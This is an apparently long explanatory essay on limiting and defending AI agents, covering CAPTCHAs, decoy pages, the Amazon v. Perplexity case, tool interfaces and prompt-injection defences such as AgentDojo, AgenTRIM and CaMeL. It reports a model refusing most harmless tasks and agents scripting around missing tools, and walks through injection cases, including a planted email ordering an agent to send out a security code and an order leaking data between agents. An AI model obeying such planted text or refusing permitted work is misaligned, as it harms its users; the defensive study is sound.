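The mildest way for a website to turn agents away is to ask them to leave it alone in robots.txt, a public file that websites have long used to list the automated visitors they don't want. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Amazon added ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages for ChatGPT's users, to its list. The file isn't legally binding, and a bot can ignore it, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out.

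A CAPTCHA is a test that visitors must pass before they can open a page. In the classic kind, they type distorted letters or pick out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who set out the idea in 2003, wanted puzzles that nearly all people could solve and no existing program could. They recognised that programs would eventually solve the puzzles and saw an advantage in this, since anyone who wrote such a program would have solved a hard problem in AI. Many newer services rarely show a puzzle. They estimate from the browser and the visitor's behaviour whether a person is present, and challenge only visitors who look suspicious.

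A CAPTCHA is meant to keep programs out of a website by setting a task that people can do and machines can't. It works only as long as such tasks exist. In 2023 Andrew Searles and colleagues timed 1,400 people solving a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published results for programs written to solve particular types. On most of the types they could compare, the programs were faster and more accurate than the people.

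General-purpose agents were worse at these puzzles than the specialised programs. Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark with 20 types of puzzle, tested agents built on leading models of the time. The best, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, compared with 93.3% for people. The puzzles were therefore a real barrier in 2025, but of the same kind as OSWorld's screenshots, on which models passed the human score in early 2026. A site owner can't safely assume that the gap still exists.

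Making the puzzles harder is a poor response because it also makes them harder for people, especially those with disabilities. A blind visitor can't pick out traffic lights, and the usual alternative, a recording of distorted speech, is no help to someone who is also deaf. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, has warned about this since 2005. Puzzles can also defeat people with dyslexia or limited use of their hands.

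Removing button labels to confuse agents would also harm blind visitors, whose screen readers depend on those labels. Agents that work from screenshots don't need them, so as models get better at reading screens, more of the harm from this measure falls on disabled people and less on agents. Agent-ready markup, by contrast, helps disabled people, since screen readers also use some of the labels that Elnaffar and Rashidi added.

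Obstruction also stops agents whose users have every right to be on the site. A customer may ask an agent to reorder printer ink, and some disabled people may find an agent easier to use than the shop's own pages. A CAPTCHA checks whether a person is at the keyboard, so it can't distinguish an agent that buys ink for a customer from one that tests stolen passwords.

### Decoy pages and decoy servers

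A site can also let an unwanted crawler in and waste its resources. In March 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, introduced AI Labyrinth. When its systems classify a crawler as collecting pages against the owner's wishes, they add links to pages written by a language model. Those pages link to more of the same, so the crawler uses time and computing power on text unrelated to the site. Cloudflare based the decoy pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation.

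Human visitors don't see the links in Cloudflare's labyrinth, so anyone who follows several in a row is almost certainly a bot. Cloudflare uses this to recognise the same bot elsewhere. This detection may be more useful than wasting the bot's time, since a large crawler needs few resources to fetch an extra page. Cloudflare's announcement described how the labyrinth works but included no measurements of its effect on particular models. The labyrinth was aimed mainly at crawlers that gather text for training, so the announcement provides little evidence of how an agent with a specific task would behave.

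In 2024 Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese built Mantis, a system that defends networks against attacking agents by setting up decoy services with apparent weaknesses. Legitimate users have no reason to visit these services, but attacking agents look for such weaknesses. When an agent connects, the decoy's reply includes hidden instructions, which the agent may mistake for part of its task. These instructions can keep the agent occupied where it does no harm, or turn it against the attacker's own machine. In its developers' tests with leading 2024 models, Mantis succeeded against more than 95% of attacks.

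Daniel Ayzenshteyn, Roy Weiss and Yisroel Mirsky described a broader approach in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, presented at USENIX Security 2025. They place short pieces of text throughout a network for an attacking agent to read. Some of the text hides or disguises valuable files, some draws the agent towards a decoy that raises an alarm, and some stalls it. The techniques exploit weaknesses the researchers saw in language models, including limited memory, a tendency to treat whatever they read as true, and a tendency to pursue one promising lead for too long. The defences disrupted agents built on the models of the time in tests on practice machines like those used in hacking competitions.

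Both defences are presentation limits, because the real files stay where they were. An ideal agent would treat a suspiciously easy target as a possible decoy. The results are therefore specific to the models tested, and developers have worked hard to make newer models less likely to obey planted text, because such text can also be used against an agent's own user. GPT-6 Astra's strong results on simulated networks don't show whether decoys still work, because AISI's hardest range contained no decoys.

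Decoys that raise an alarm may stay effective longer than decoys that confuse agents. A single contact is enough to reveal an intruder, and GPT-6 Astra was weak at evading detection in Irregular's tests. Alarm decoys also have few side effects inside a company's network, because ordinary users stay away from fake services. On a public shop's pages, however, decoy text would also reach agents that work for paying customers.

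### Amazon's case against Perplexity

If a technical barrier is weak, a site owner can ask a court to forbid agents from crossing it. Amazon tried this against Perplexity, an AI company that released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet works much like Google Chrome but includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step, so it needs no API or special markup from Amazon.

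The barrier in this case was the user-agent string, a line of text that browsers send to each site to name the software making the request. Amazon could have blocked Comet's agent if the string had disclosed that it was active, but Perplexity chose not to disclose this. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

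Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, did not offer to add a product to an existing delivery, and appeared to put customers' data at risk. Amazon sued in November. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising and upselling.

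Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. According to Jones Day, the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data they had obtained. It would have forced Perplexity to obey a request that it could otherwise ignore. But Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order on 17 March, before it took effect.

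The appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court, focused on the word "access". The law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the one accessing it must be a person. The Assistant is a tool, so the judges asked whether Perplexity had used it to access Amazon's computers. They concluded that the user had accessed them, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

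Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that sent messages on Facebook through its users' accounts. Smith noted that the earlier court had assumed that Power Ventures had access and discussed only whether it had permission. The Assistant does more than passively collect data, so precedents in Perplexity's favour didn't fit exactly either. Because the law was unclear, the judges followed the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary customers who helped the Assistant get in.

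The evidence of harm was also weak. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks, and only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon. The judges thought that an injunction would needlessly restrict consumers' choice. They also stressed that the decision was narrow. The outcome might be different if Perplexity exercised more control over the Assistant, and Amazon remained free to set rules for its customers in its terms of service.

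The argument over who gains access depends on how the agent is built. The Assistant runs in a browser on the user's machine. An agent that visits Amazon from a browser on its developer's servers would connect to Amazon's computers directly, and the court's reasoning might not protect it, even if it saw the same pages and clicked the same buttons as the Assistant.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should set the terms on which agents enter (MLex, 2026). Desai and Riedl also think sellers can discipline agents, but in their view sellers already have the power that Amazon was asking a court for. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

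Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The case continues there. Contract law fits better because Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, which can forbid agents. Relying on it also moves some of the risk to customers, because they agreed to the terms.

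The evening before, Amazon had also begun to block Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse and that it cited security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent can use passwords without seeing them.

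Amazon evidently recognised Muse even though, according to Amazon, the agent didn't identify itself. Such a barrier can work for a while against a large company that has other business with Amazon and a reputation to protect. It protects less well against an anonymous attacker, whom neither a lawsuit nor a lost partnership would deter. In November, Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that the two companies were in talks to lift the block, with advertising and search among the main issues.

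## The same powers offered as tools or as typed commands

A developer can let an agent act through ready-made tools or typed commands. Many toolsets follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that programs use to offer tools to agents. Each tool has a name, a description and fields for the model to fill in. On a command line, the model writes the whole command. If both routes allow the same actions, they differ only in how those actions are presented.

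In practice, tools and typed commands rarely give an agent the same powers. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 office tasks across three business platforms. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent with a catalogue of MCP tools completed 32.9% of the tasks, and an agent with a terminal completed 72.7%. But the catalogue for one platform, ServiceNow, lacked the tools for 210 of its 330 tasks. Another agent, with no terminal and only a general tool that could send any request to the platform, completed 73.5%. The catalogue agent did badly because its tools lacked necessary actions and fields, not because of the tool format.

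Agents also don't always use the interface a researcher assigns them. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) attached MCP tools in 21 runs where agents could also reach the same code repository in other ways. Agents used only the MCP tools in six runs and only the shell in another six. Telling agents to use the assigned interface made little difference. Removing the login details for the other route worked better, though in 2 of 17 recorded MCP runs the agent still never called an MCP tool.

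### One list of actions, two ways to write them

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, kept the agent's powers fixed by generating both interfaces from a single list of permitted actions. Each entry names an operation and the details it needs. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one such action is walking to a desk:

| Interface | What the model writes |
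|---|---|
| MCP | `{"name": "alfworld__go", "arguments": {"destination": "desk 1"}}` |
| Command line | `bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'` |

The harness translates either line into the game's own command, "go to desk 1", which the same software then checks and carries out. Unlike a real shell, this command line accepts only the listed commands, so the model can't write scripts the way a coding agent with bash can.

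Shi and colleagues tested six small or inexpensive models, all well behind the leading ones of late 2026. Each attempted 134 tasks in ALFWorld, 100 in a simulated shop called WebShop, and 100 in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments. These are the scores out of 100, with the command line (CLI) first:

| Model | ALFWorld, CLI / MCP | WebShop, CLI / MCP | ScienceWorld, CLI / MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
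| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

Neither form is better overall. MCP had the higher score in 8 of the 18 comparisons, and the median gap was about 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks. The 36.6-point gap for Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld is far too large to be chance. Invalid requests don't seem to explain it, because 22.6% of the model's attempts failed with either interface. More likely, the model chose less useful valid actions. Qwen3-32B did slightly better with MCP on the same tasks. The gaps don't shrink steadily as models improve, although DeepSeek, the strongest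 model overall, never had one above 4 points.

### How a small slip changes a run

One shopping task, to find a men's dress shirt, shows how the form of a command can affect the rest of the task. On the command line, the agent had to put any search of several words in quotation marks. The apostrophe in "men's" ended the quotation early, so the harness rejected the search. The agent searched again without the apostrophe, but later ran out of steps. With MCP, the apostrophe caused no trouble, and the agent bought a suitable shirt.

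Models also differed in how well they recovered from such errors. When Qwen3-4B corrected a failed request in WebShop, the harness accepted the correction 50% of the time on the command line and 77% of the time with MCP. The model went on to complete the task in 18% of cases on the command line and 34% with MCP.

Shi and colleagues compared 2,004 pairs of runs and found that 94.3% diverged, usually early and usually because the agent chose a different action. They don't report how often two runs with the same interface diverge, so the figure is hard to interpret.

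They also froze 338 moments in the games and separately varied how the interface described the actions, how it reported errors, and how the model had to write its answer. The answer format often mattered most. For Qwen3-32B in ALFWorld, requiring a typed command raised the share of unreadable answers by 84.4 percentage points on average. In ordinary play, however, only 5.7% of that model's command-line attempts failed for any reason. The frozen moments were a selected sample, and the model answered with more randomness than in ordinary play, so the 84.4-point increase is weak evidence of everyday error rates.

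### Keeping the decision and repairing the wording

DART, a repair method from the same study, separates choosing an action from writing it down. It steps in when a request fails without changing anything in the environment:

1. The model chooses an action again, in a simple format that doesn't depend on the interface.
2. The harness checks that the action is currently allowed, then fixes that choice.
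3. The model writes the chosen action in the form the interface requires. The harness accepts it only if it translates back into exactly the same action.
4. If that fails, the model gets one more try at the wording but can't switch to another action.

The decision that DART preserves is therefore a new one, since a garbled request may not reveal what the model originally meant.

In one WebShop run, the agent was trying to buy a pillow whose size included inch marks. The command line treated the inch marks as quotation marks and dropped them, so no button on the page matched. DART kept the choice of button fixed, and on the last try the model wrote the marks in a way that the command line preserved, and the agent bought the pillow.

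Shi and colleagues tested DART only with Gemini-2.5-Flash:

| Benchmark | Change in score, CLI | Change in score, MCP | Change in tokens per task, CLI | Change in tokens per task, MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +1.5 | +9.0 | −800 | −27,100 |
| WebShop | +0.8 | +4.4 | +4,800 | −11,200 |
| ScienceWorld | +6.7 | +5.3 | +1,600 | −4,300 |

All six scores rose, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from preserving the decision. Only four repairs reached the last step, and three succeeded. The rest of the benefit must come from asking the model to choose and write out the action again, and there was no test of that without fixing the choice. Chance may also have helped. In the main comparison, Gemini made about 840 calls in WebShop with MCP, and 0.4% of its attempts failed, or three or four. Repairing them would barely produce a gain of 4.4 points even if each repair rescued a whole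 task.

### A payment that may have gone through

DART handles requests that had no effect, but a request that may have had one is more dangerous. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) calls a tool callable if an agent can send it a valid request, and operable if the agent can also work out what to do when something goes wrong.

Suppose an agent sends a request to pay a $500 invoice and gets back only a timeout. If the request never reached the bank, the agent should send it again. If the bank paid but its reply got lost, a second request would pay the supplier twice. If the payment has gone through in 30% of such timeouts, an agent that always retries pays twice in 30% of them, and one that never retries leaves the invoice unpaid in the other 70%. A better model can choose the less harmful option, but it can't determine from the timeout whether the bank paid.

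Wang writes Γ(h) for what the interface shows after a history h, and A(h) for the set of next steps that would be safe. An interface is ambiguous between histories h and h′ when

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

The histories look the same to the agent, but no next step is safe in both. If the agent can stop and ask a person, that step is often safe in both, so the definition fits best when the agent has to finish the job alone.

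A status field removes the first condition, because an agent that can look up the invoice and read "paid" or "rejected" can tell the histories apart. The field has to be reliable, though. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that a payment may still be in progress, or may have finished without showing up yet, so finding no record of it doesn't make a retry safe.

A repeat-safe request removes the second condition. The agent attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the payment. If the bank receives another request with the same key, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Retrying is then safe whether or not the first payment went through, even though the agent still doesn't know which happened. This works only if the agent reuses the key and the service honours it. One of the test tools in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) publishes posts on four social networks,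 only one of which honours the key.

### Measured effects on recovery and safety

Wang tested these ideas by changing only the interface while keeping the model, task, starting state and planned failure the same. To imitate the payment problem, the test software let an action take effect and then discarded the reply. Wang judged results by the stored records, not by the agent's own account, and counted a refusal as correct when the task called for one.

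The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the pooled results:

| Added to the interface | Outcome | Change in percentage points | 95% interval for the size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to resume an interrupted request | Successful recovery | +100 | 100 to 100 |
| A lasting record of work in progress | Successful recovery | +100 | 100 to 100 |
| Protection against repeated effects | Duplicate actions | −56.9 | 37.5 to 76.4 |
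| Checks for outdated records and lost permissions | Unsafe changes | −50.0 | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| A way to verify the result | False final reports | −27.8 | 18.1 to 37.5 |

The last row is based on 144 matched pairs and the others on 72 each. The perfect recovery results are less impressive than they look, because the tests interrupted the agent or erased its working state and then withheld the one feature designed to handle that failure. The safety results are more informative, since an agent could have avoided some of those errors by being careful.

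GPT-5.6 Sol was more careful and already avoided unsupported claims, so verification did not reduce its false reports. It cut them by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek. Protection against duplicates also helped GPT less than the other two models. A better model can therefore make up for the lack of some of these features, but it can't recover a record that no longer exists.

Wang's interfaces offer the same business operations but not the same information, so the comparison doesn't test presentation alone. Most of the services were simulated. In a smaller test with a real database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones produced none. Because Wang caused the failures deliberately, the results don't show how often they happen in practice.

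Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, found a similar benefit from checking whether an action had worked before repeating it. They also used idempotency keys. When faults were frequent, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on a task that included sending a customer one welcome message, and from 76% to 20% on recording an invoice. The test used one small model, two simulated tasks and 25 runs per condition. It also favored the new method, because the comparison agent was told to retry without checking.

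### Fewer accidents but no ceiling

Studies that hold an agent's powers fixed can show how its interface affects which permitted actions it chooses and how often its mistakes do harm. A clearer interface can prevent accidents, especially with weaker models. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) ran three coding models 11,700 times on 65 tasks with six toolsets of similar power. The share of tasks solved hardly depended on the toolset. But when Qwen3Coder-30B had simple search and edit tools as well as bash, its broken edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run. SWE-agent's syntax check had similarly caught bad edits in 2024. Qwen3Coder-30B's chance of succeeding in all nine attempts at a task rose from 2.0% to 9.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 25.2% to 28.3%.

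None of this limits an agent that aims to do something harmful. An idempotency key prevents an accidental second payment because the agent reuses the key. An agent that intends to pay twice, or has been tricked into it by an attacker, can attach a new key. To prevent that, the bank would have to refuse any second payment on a paid invoice, which would be an access limit.

Leaving a tool out of a catalogue doesn't always limit what an agent can do. Bechard and colleagues tested an agent that had a catalogue of tools, and on 12 ServiceNow tasks it needed data that none of its tools could fetch. It got the data by creating and running a script on the platform's own server, which is harder to audit than an ordinary tool call.

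## Fewer tools as a defence against planted instructions

Agents that lacked a tool for fetching some data sometimes wrote a script to get it, because they were trying to finish a job for their users. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to make the agent work for them instead, by planting text that reads like an instruction in an email, web page or other material the agent will read. Developers train models to ignore such text, and a harness can also remove the tools an agent would need to obey it.

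### A stranger's request in the inbox

Suppose Emma asks her agent to summarise this morning's emails. One is from a stranger and contains a paragraph addressed to the agent and signed with Emma's name. In it, the stranger tells the agent to find a security code in her inbox and send it to an outside address before starting on the summary. The harness adds the email to the record, so the model has Emma's request and the stranger's paragraph in one stream of text. If it treats the paragraph as Emma's, it sends the code and then writes a good summary, and Emma doesn't notice anything wrong.

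The programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in 2022. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input and ignore them in another. Many defences add a second model to look for planted instructions. Willison thinks even a model that catches 99% of them is inadequate, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

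### AgentDojo's separate scores

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most of this research uses. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and a set of goals for the attacker, such as moving money to the attacker's account. Each security test pairs a task with a goal from the same setting. The first version had 629 pairs, and later versions have 949. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could put it, such as the body of an email that the agent has to read.

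After each run, a short program checks whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might fool it too. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark also gives agents the attacker's goals as ordinary requests to test whether the agents can achieve those goals at all.

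AgentDojo reports the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed. No single measure is enough, because an agent that does nothing resists every attack. Only about 1% of attacks succeeded against Command R+, a weak model, but it completed only a quarter of the ordinary tasks.

An attack's success depends heavily on its wording. With GPT-4o as the agent, a plain order to ignore previous instructions worked 5.4% of the time, while a fake message from the user, like the one in Emma's inbox, worked 57.7% of the time. In another test, using the wrong user's name in the fake message cut its success rate from 45.8% to 23.2%. A low success rate can therefore result from a poorly written attack as well as from a good defence.

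### Picking tools before reading anything

AgentDojo's tool filter is the simplest way to restrict tools. Before the agent reads any outside material, the harness gives the model the user's request and the list of tools, and prompts it to pick the ones the task needs. The harness removes the others until the task is over. For Emma's summary, the model would keep the tool for reading email and drop the one for sending it. Even if the agent then tried to follow the stranger's instructions, it would be unable to send the code.

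Debenedetti and colleagues report that the filter reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the ordinary tasks only involve reading, while the attacker usually needs to send or change something.

In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack. If Emma asks the agent to email the summary to her manager, the agent has to keep the tool for sending email. Choosing the tools more carefully cannot help in those cases. If the attacks in that 17% succeeded against GPT-4o as often as they did without a filter, about 10% of all attacks would succeed, which is not far from the measured rate.

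The filter is also less effective when the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has seen some results. In a long conversation, planted text could tell the agent to wait for a later task that brings back the right tool, although AgentDojo doesn't test this. Some attacks don't require the agent to use a tool. For example, a hotel's listing can include an instruction to recommend that hotel, and an agent with only a search tool can still follow it.

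The filter's effect on usefulness is uncertain because measurements of the undefended agent differ. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a completion rate of 73.1% for GPT-4o with the filter and no attack. Debenedetti and colleagues had measured 69.0% without any defence, so by that comparison the filter seems to have helped slightly, perhaps by keeping the model focused on the request. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give 83.0% for the undefended agent, and against that baseline the filter lowers the completion rate by about ten points.

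### Choosing again at every step

A filter that acts only once has to allow every tool the agent might need during the task. Under the security rule of least privilege, the agent would have each power only while it needs it. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) does this by working out a new set of tools at each step.

Before the agent goes into use, AgenTRIM makes an inventory of its tools and labels each as low or high risk. By default, tools that only read are low risk, and tools that make lasting changes are high risk. When the agent proposes its next calls, the harness applies a fixed rule:

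- If all the proposed tools are low risk, the agent can use any low-risk tool.
- If all of them are high risk, it can use only the ones it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, it gets the low-risk tools and has to ask for the others again later.

A language model then judges each high-risk call before it runs. The model receives only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning.

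If a hijacked agent proposes a single payment, the fixed rule alone would not stop it, because the harness would offer it the payment tool. In that case the protection comes from the judge, but another model writes the judge's summary from the request, the calls so far and their results, which can include the attacker's text. So AgenTRIM limits which tools an agent can use by accident, but it still depends on a model's judgement to stop a direct attack.

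Betser and colleagues found that AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate on AgentDojo than the undefended agent or any of the benchmark's own defences, including the tool filter. It also completed more tasks than the undefended agent, with and without attacks. If that result holds up, restricting tools step by step doesn't make an agent less useful. In a comparison with other research defences, AgenTRIM again let few attacks through and completed the most tasks. But the researchers took the other defences' results from those defences' original papers, so some of the differences may come from the test conditions.

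Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, published in June, make the decision depend on recorded facts instead. The harness keeps a set of facts, s, that hold at the current point in the task. Each tool has a set R of facts that it needs in order to run, and each risky tool also has a set α of facts that authorise its use. The harness shows the agent a risky tool only if the tool lies on the best route to the goal and

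R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s

An agent sees a tool only once everything the tool requires, and everything that authorises it, has been established. For example, an agent that only has to summarise a message never sees the sending tool, while an agent that has to send one sees the tool only after a trusted step has recorded that the recipient is confirmed.

The best route is the one with the lowest total score:

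score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk

In the experiments, each step adds 1 to a route's score, plus the step's risk multiplied by λ. The risk is 0 for reading, 1 for a change the user can undo, and 4 for something irreversible such as sending or deleting. The operator sets λ, which is 2 by default. An irreversible step therefore adds 9, as much as nine steps that only read, so the harness will choose a safe route even if it is several steps longer than a dangerous one.

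Iyer and Babu tested this rule on their own benchmark and found that it removed all unauthorised exposure of risky tools and all the targeted attacks that relied on them, while agents still finished the tasks that required authorisation. The pattern was the same with seven commercially hosted models, including Claude Opus 4. The result follows largely from the design, because the agent cannot call a tool that the harness withholds. The harness has to reject calls to hidden tools as well as leave them off the list, because a model could otherwise guess a tool's name and call it.

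The facts used to authorise a tool must also come from a source the attacker can't write to, such as the user's confirmation. When Iyer and Babu let planted text set those facts, the defence failed. The defence also offers no protection once a tool has been properly authorised. If the user has confirmed that they want to send an email, a planted instruction can still change what the agent puts in it.

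### Two models and a program

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also controls what goes into each tool call. It develops Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the agent between two models. A planner has the tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads any untrusted text so that the planner never sees it. The planner writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it and tracks where every value came from.

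Willison shows what happens when a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planner sees only this request and writes a program with three steps:

1. Fetch the last email and store it as `email`.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in `email`, accept only an answer in the form of an email address, and store it as `address`.
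3. Send a message to `address` with the subject "Meeting tomorrow" and a one-line reminder.

The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted. The quarantined model returns an address, which the interpreter also tags as untrusted because it came from `email`. The subject and the reminder count as trusted because they came from the planner, which had received only the user's request. Before the third step, the interpreter applies a rule that messages may go only to trusted recipients. The message goes out if the address is in the user's list of approved contacts; otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

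Suppose the email also contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The order may influence the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tool for forwarding email, and the program has no such step. A cleverer attacker would write that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model would then return the attacker's address, and Willison's original scheme would have sent the reminder there. In CaMeL, the address still carries its tag, so the system asks the user about the unfamiliar recipient.

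The tags can also record who may read a value, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, so a rule can stop a confidential file from going to someone outside the company. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which can't stop planted text from making the agent send secrets in a plausible message if it lets the agent send email. CaMeL checks the contents and the recipient of each call.

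Part of this protection can be proved. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) treats a similar email task with the opposite rule, which requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient. It proves that no change to the untrusted email can affect the subject or body of any message that passes the check. The attacker might receive the message, but would learn only what the planner wrote without having seen the email. The guarantee holds for any wording of the attack, however skilled the attacker is or however easily the model is misled.

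### What the restrictions cost

Bhagwatkar and colleagues collected results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, using CaMeL's published scores because they couldn't fully reproduce them:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but without attacks its task completion rate was 29 percentage points lower than that of the undefended agent in the table. Measured against AgentDojo's original 69.0%, the loss is 15 points. Under attack, CaMeL did slightly better than no defence. Its value therefore depends on how often an agent is attacked and how much damage an attack could do. Most office agents read mostly harmless email, so their users would face the lower completion rate every day but rarely need the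 protection.

The planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any, so the form of the output must be specified in advance. Ordinary agents can adapt after seeing an unexpected result. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add a description of the output to every tool before CaMeL agents did reasonably well. Whoever maintains the tools only has to write these descriptions once, but they don't help when the data itself is unexpected.

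CaMeL reduces task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent divides professional work among four others. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They used CaMeL without any rules about what data may go where, so the loss comes only from planning without seeing what the tools return. Calls blocked by a rule or waiting for a user's approval would add to it.

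### Passing orders from one agent to another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL when several agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database, and another handled messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applications to an outside address.

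The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans correctly. But the coordinator's request to the messaging agent included the summary, which still contained the planted order. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planner read the order and added an email to the plan. The applications leaked even though all three agents were running CaMeL.

The remedy was a change to the form in which agents make requests. In the original version, one agent called another with a single piece of text. In the new one, called multi-CaMeL, the call has two fields, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool, and the receiving planner never sees the data field. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the versions on AgentDojo tasks that they had divided among several agents. These are the shares of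 attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL in individual agents had passed from one agent to another in this way. The extra field lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

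The bottom rows also show that models have become better at resisting attacks without added defences. In 2024, more capable models were often easier to attack, because weak ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the ordinary ones. GPT-5.5 completed 87% of the ordinary tasks and resisted every attack on its own. On this benchmark, CaMeL makes GPT-5.5 less useful without measurably improving its protection. Fable 5's low rate is harder to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it took the setting for a security test.

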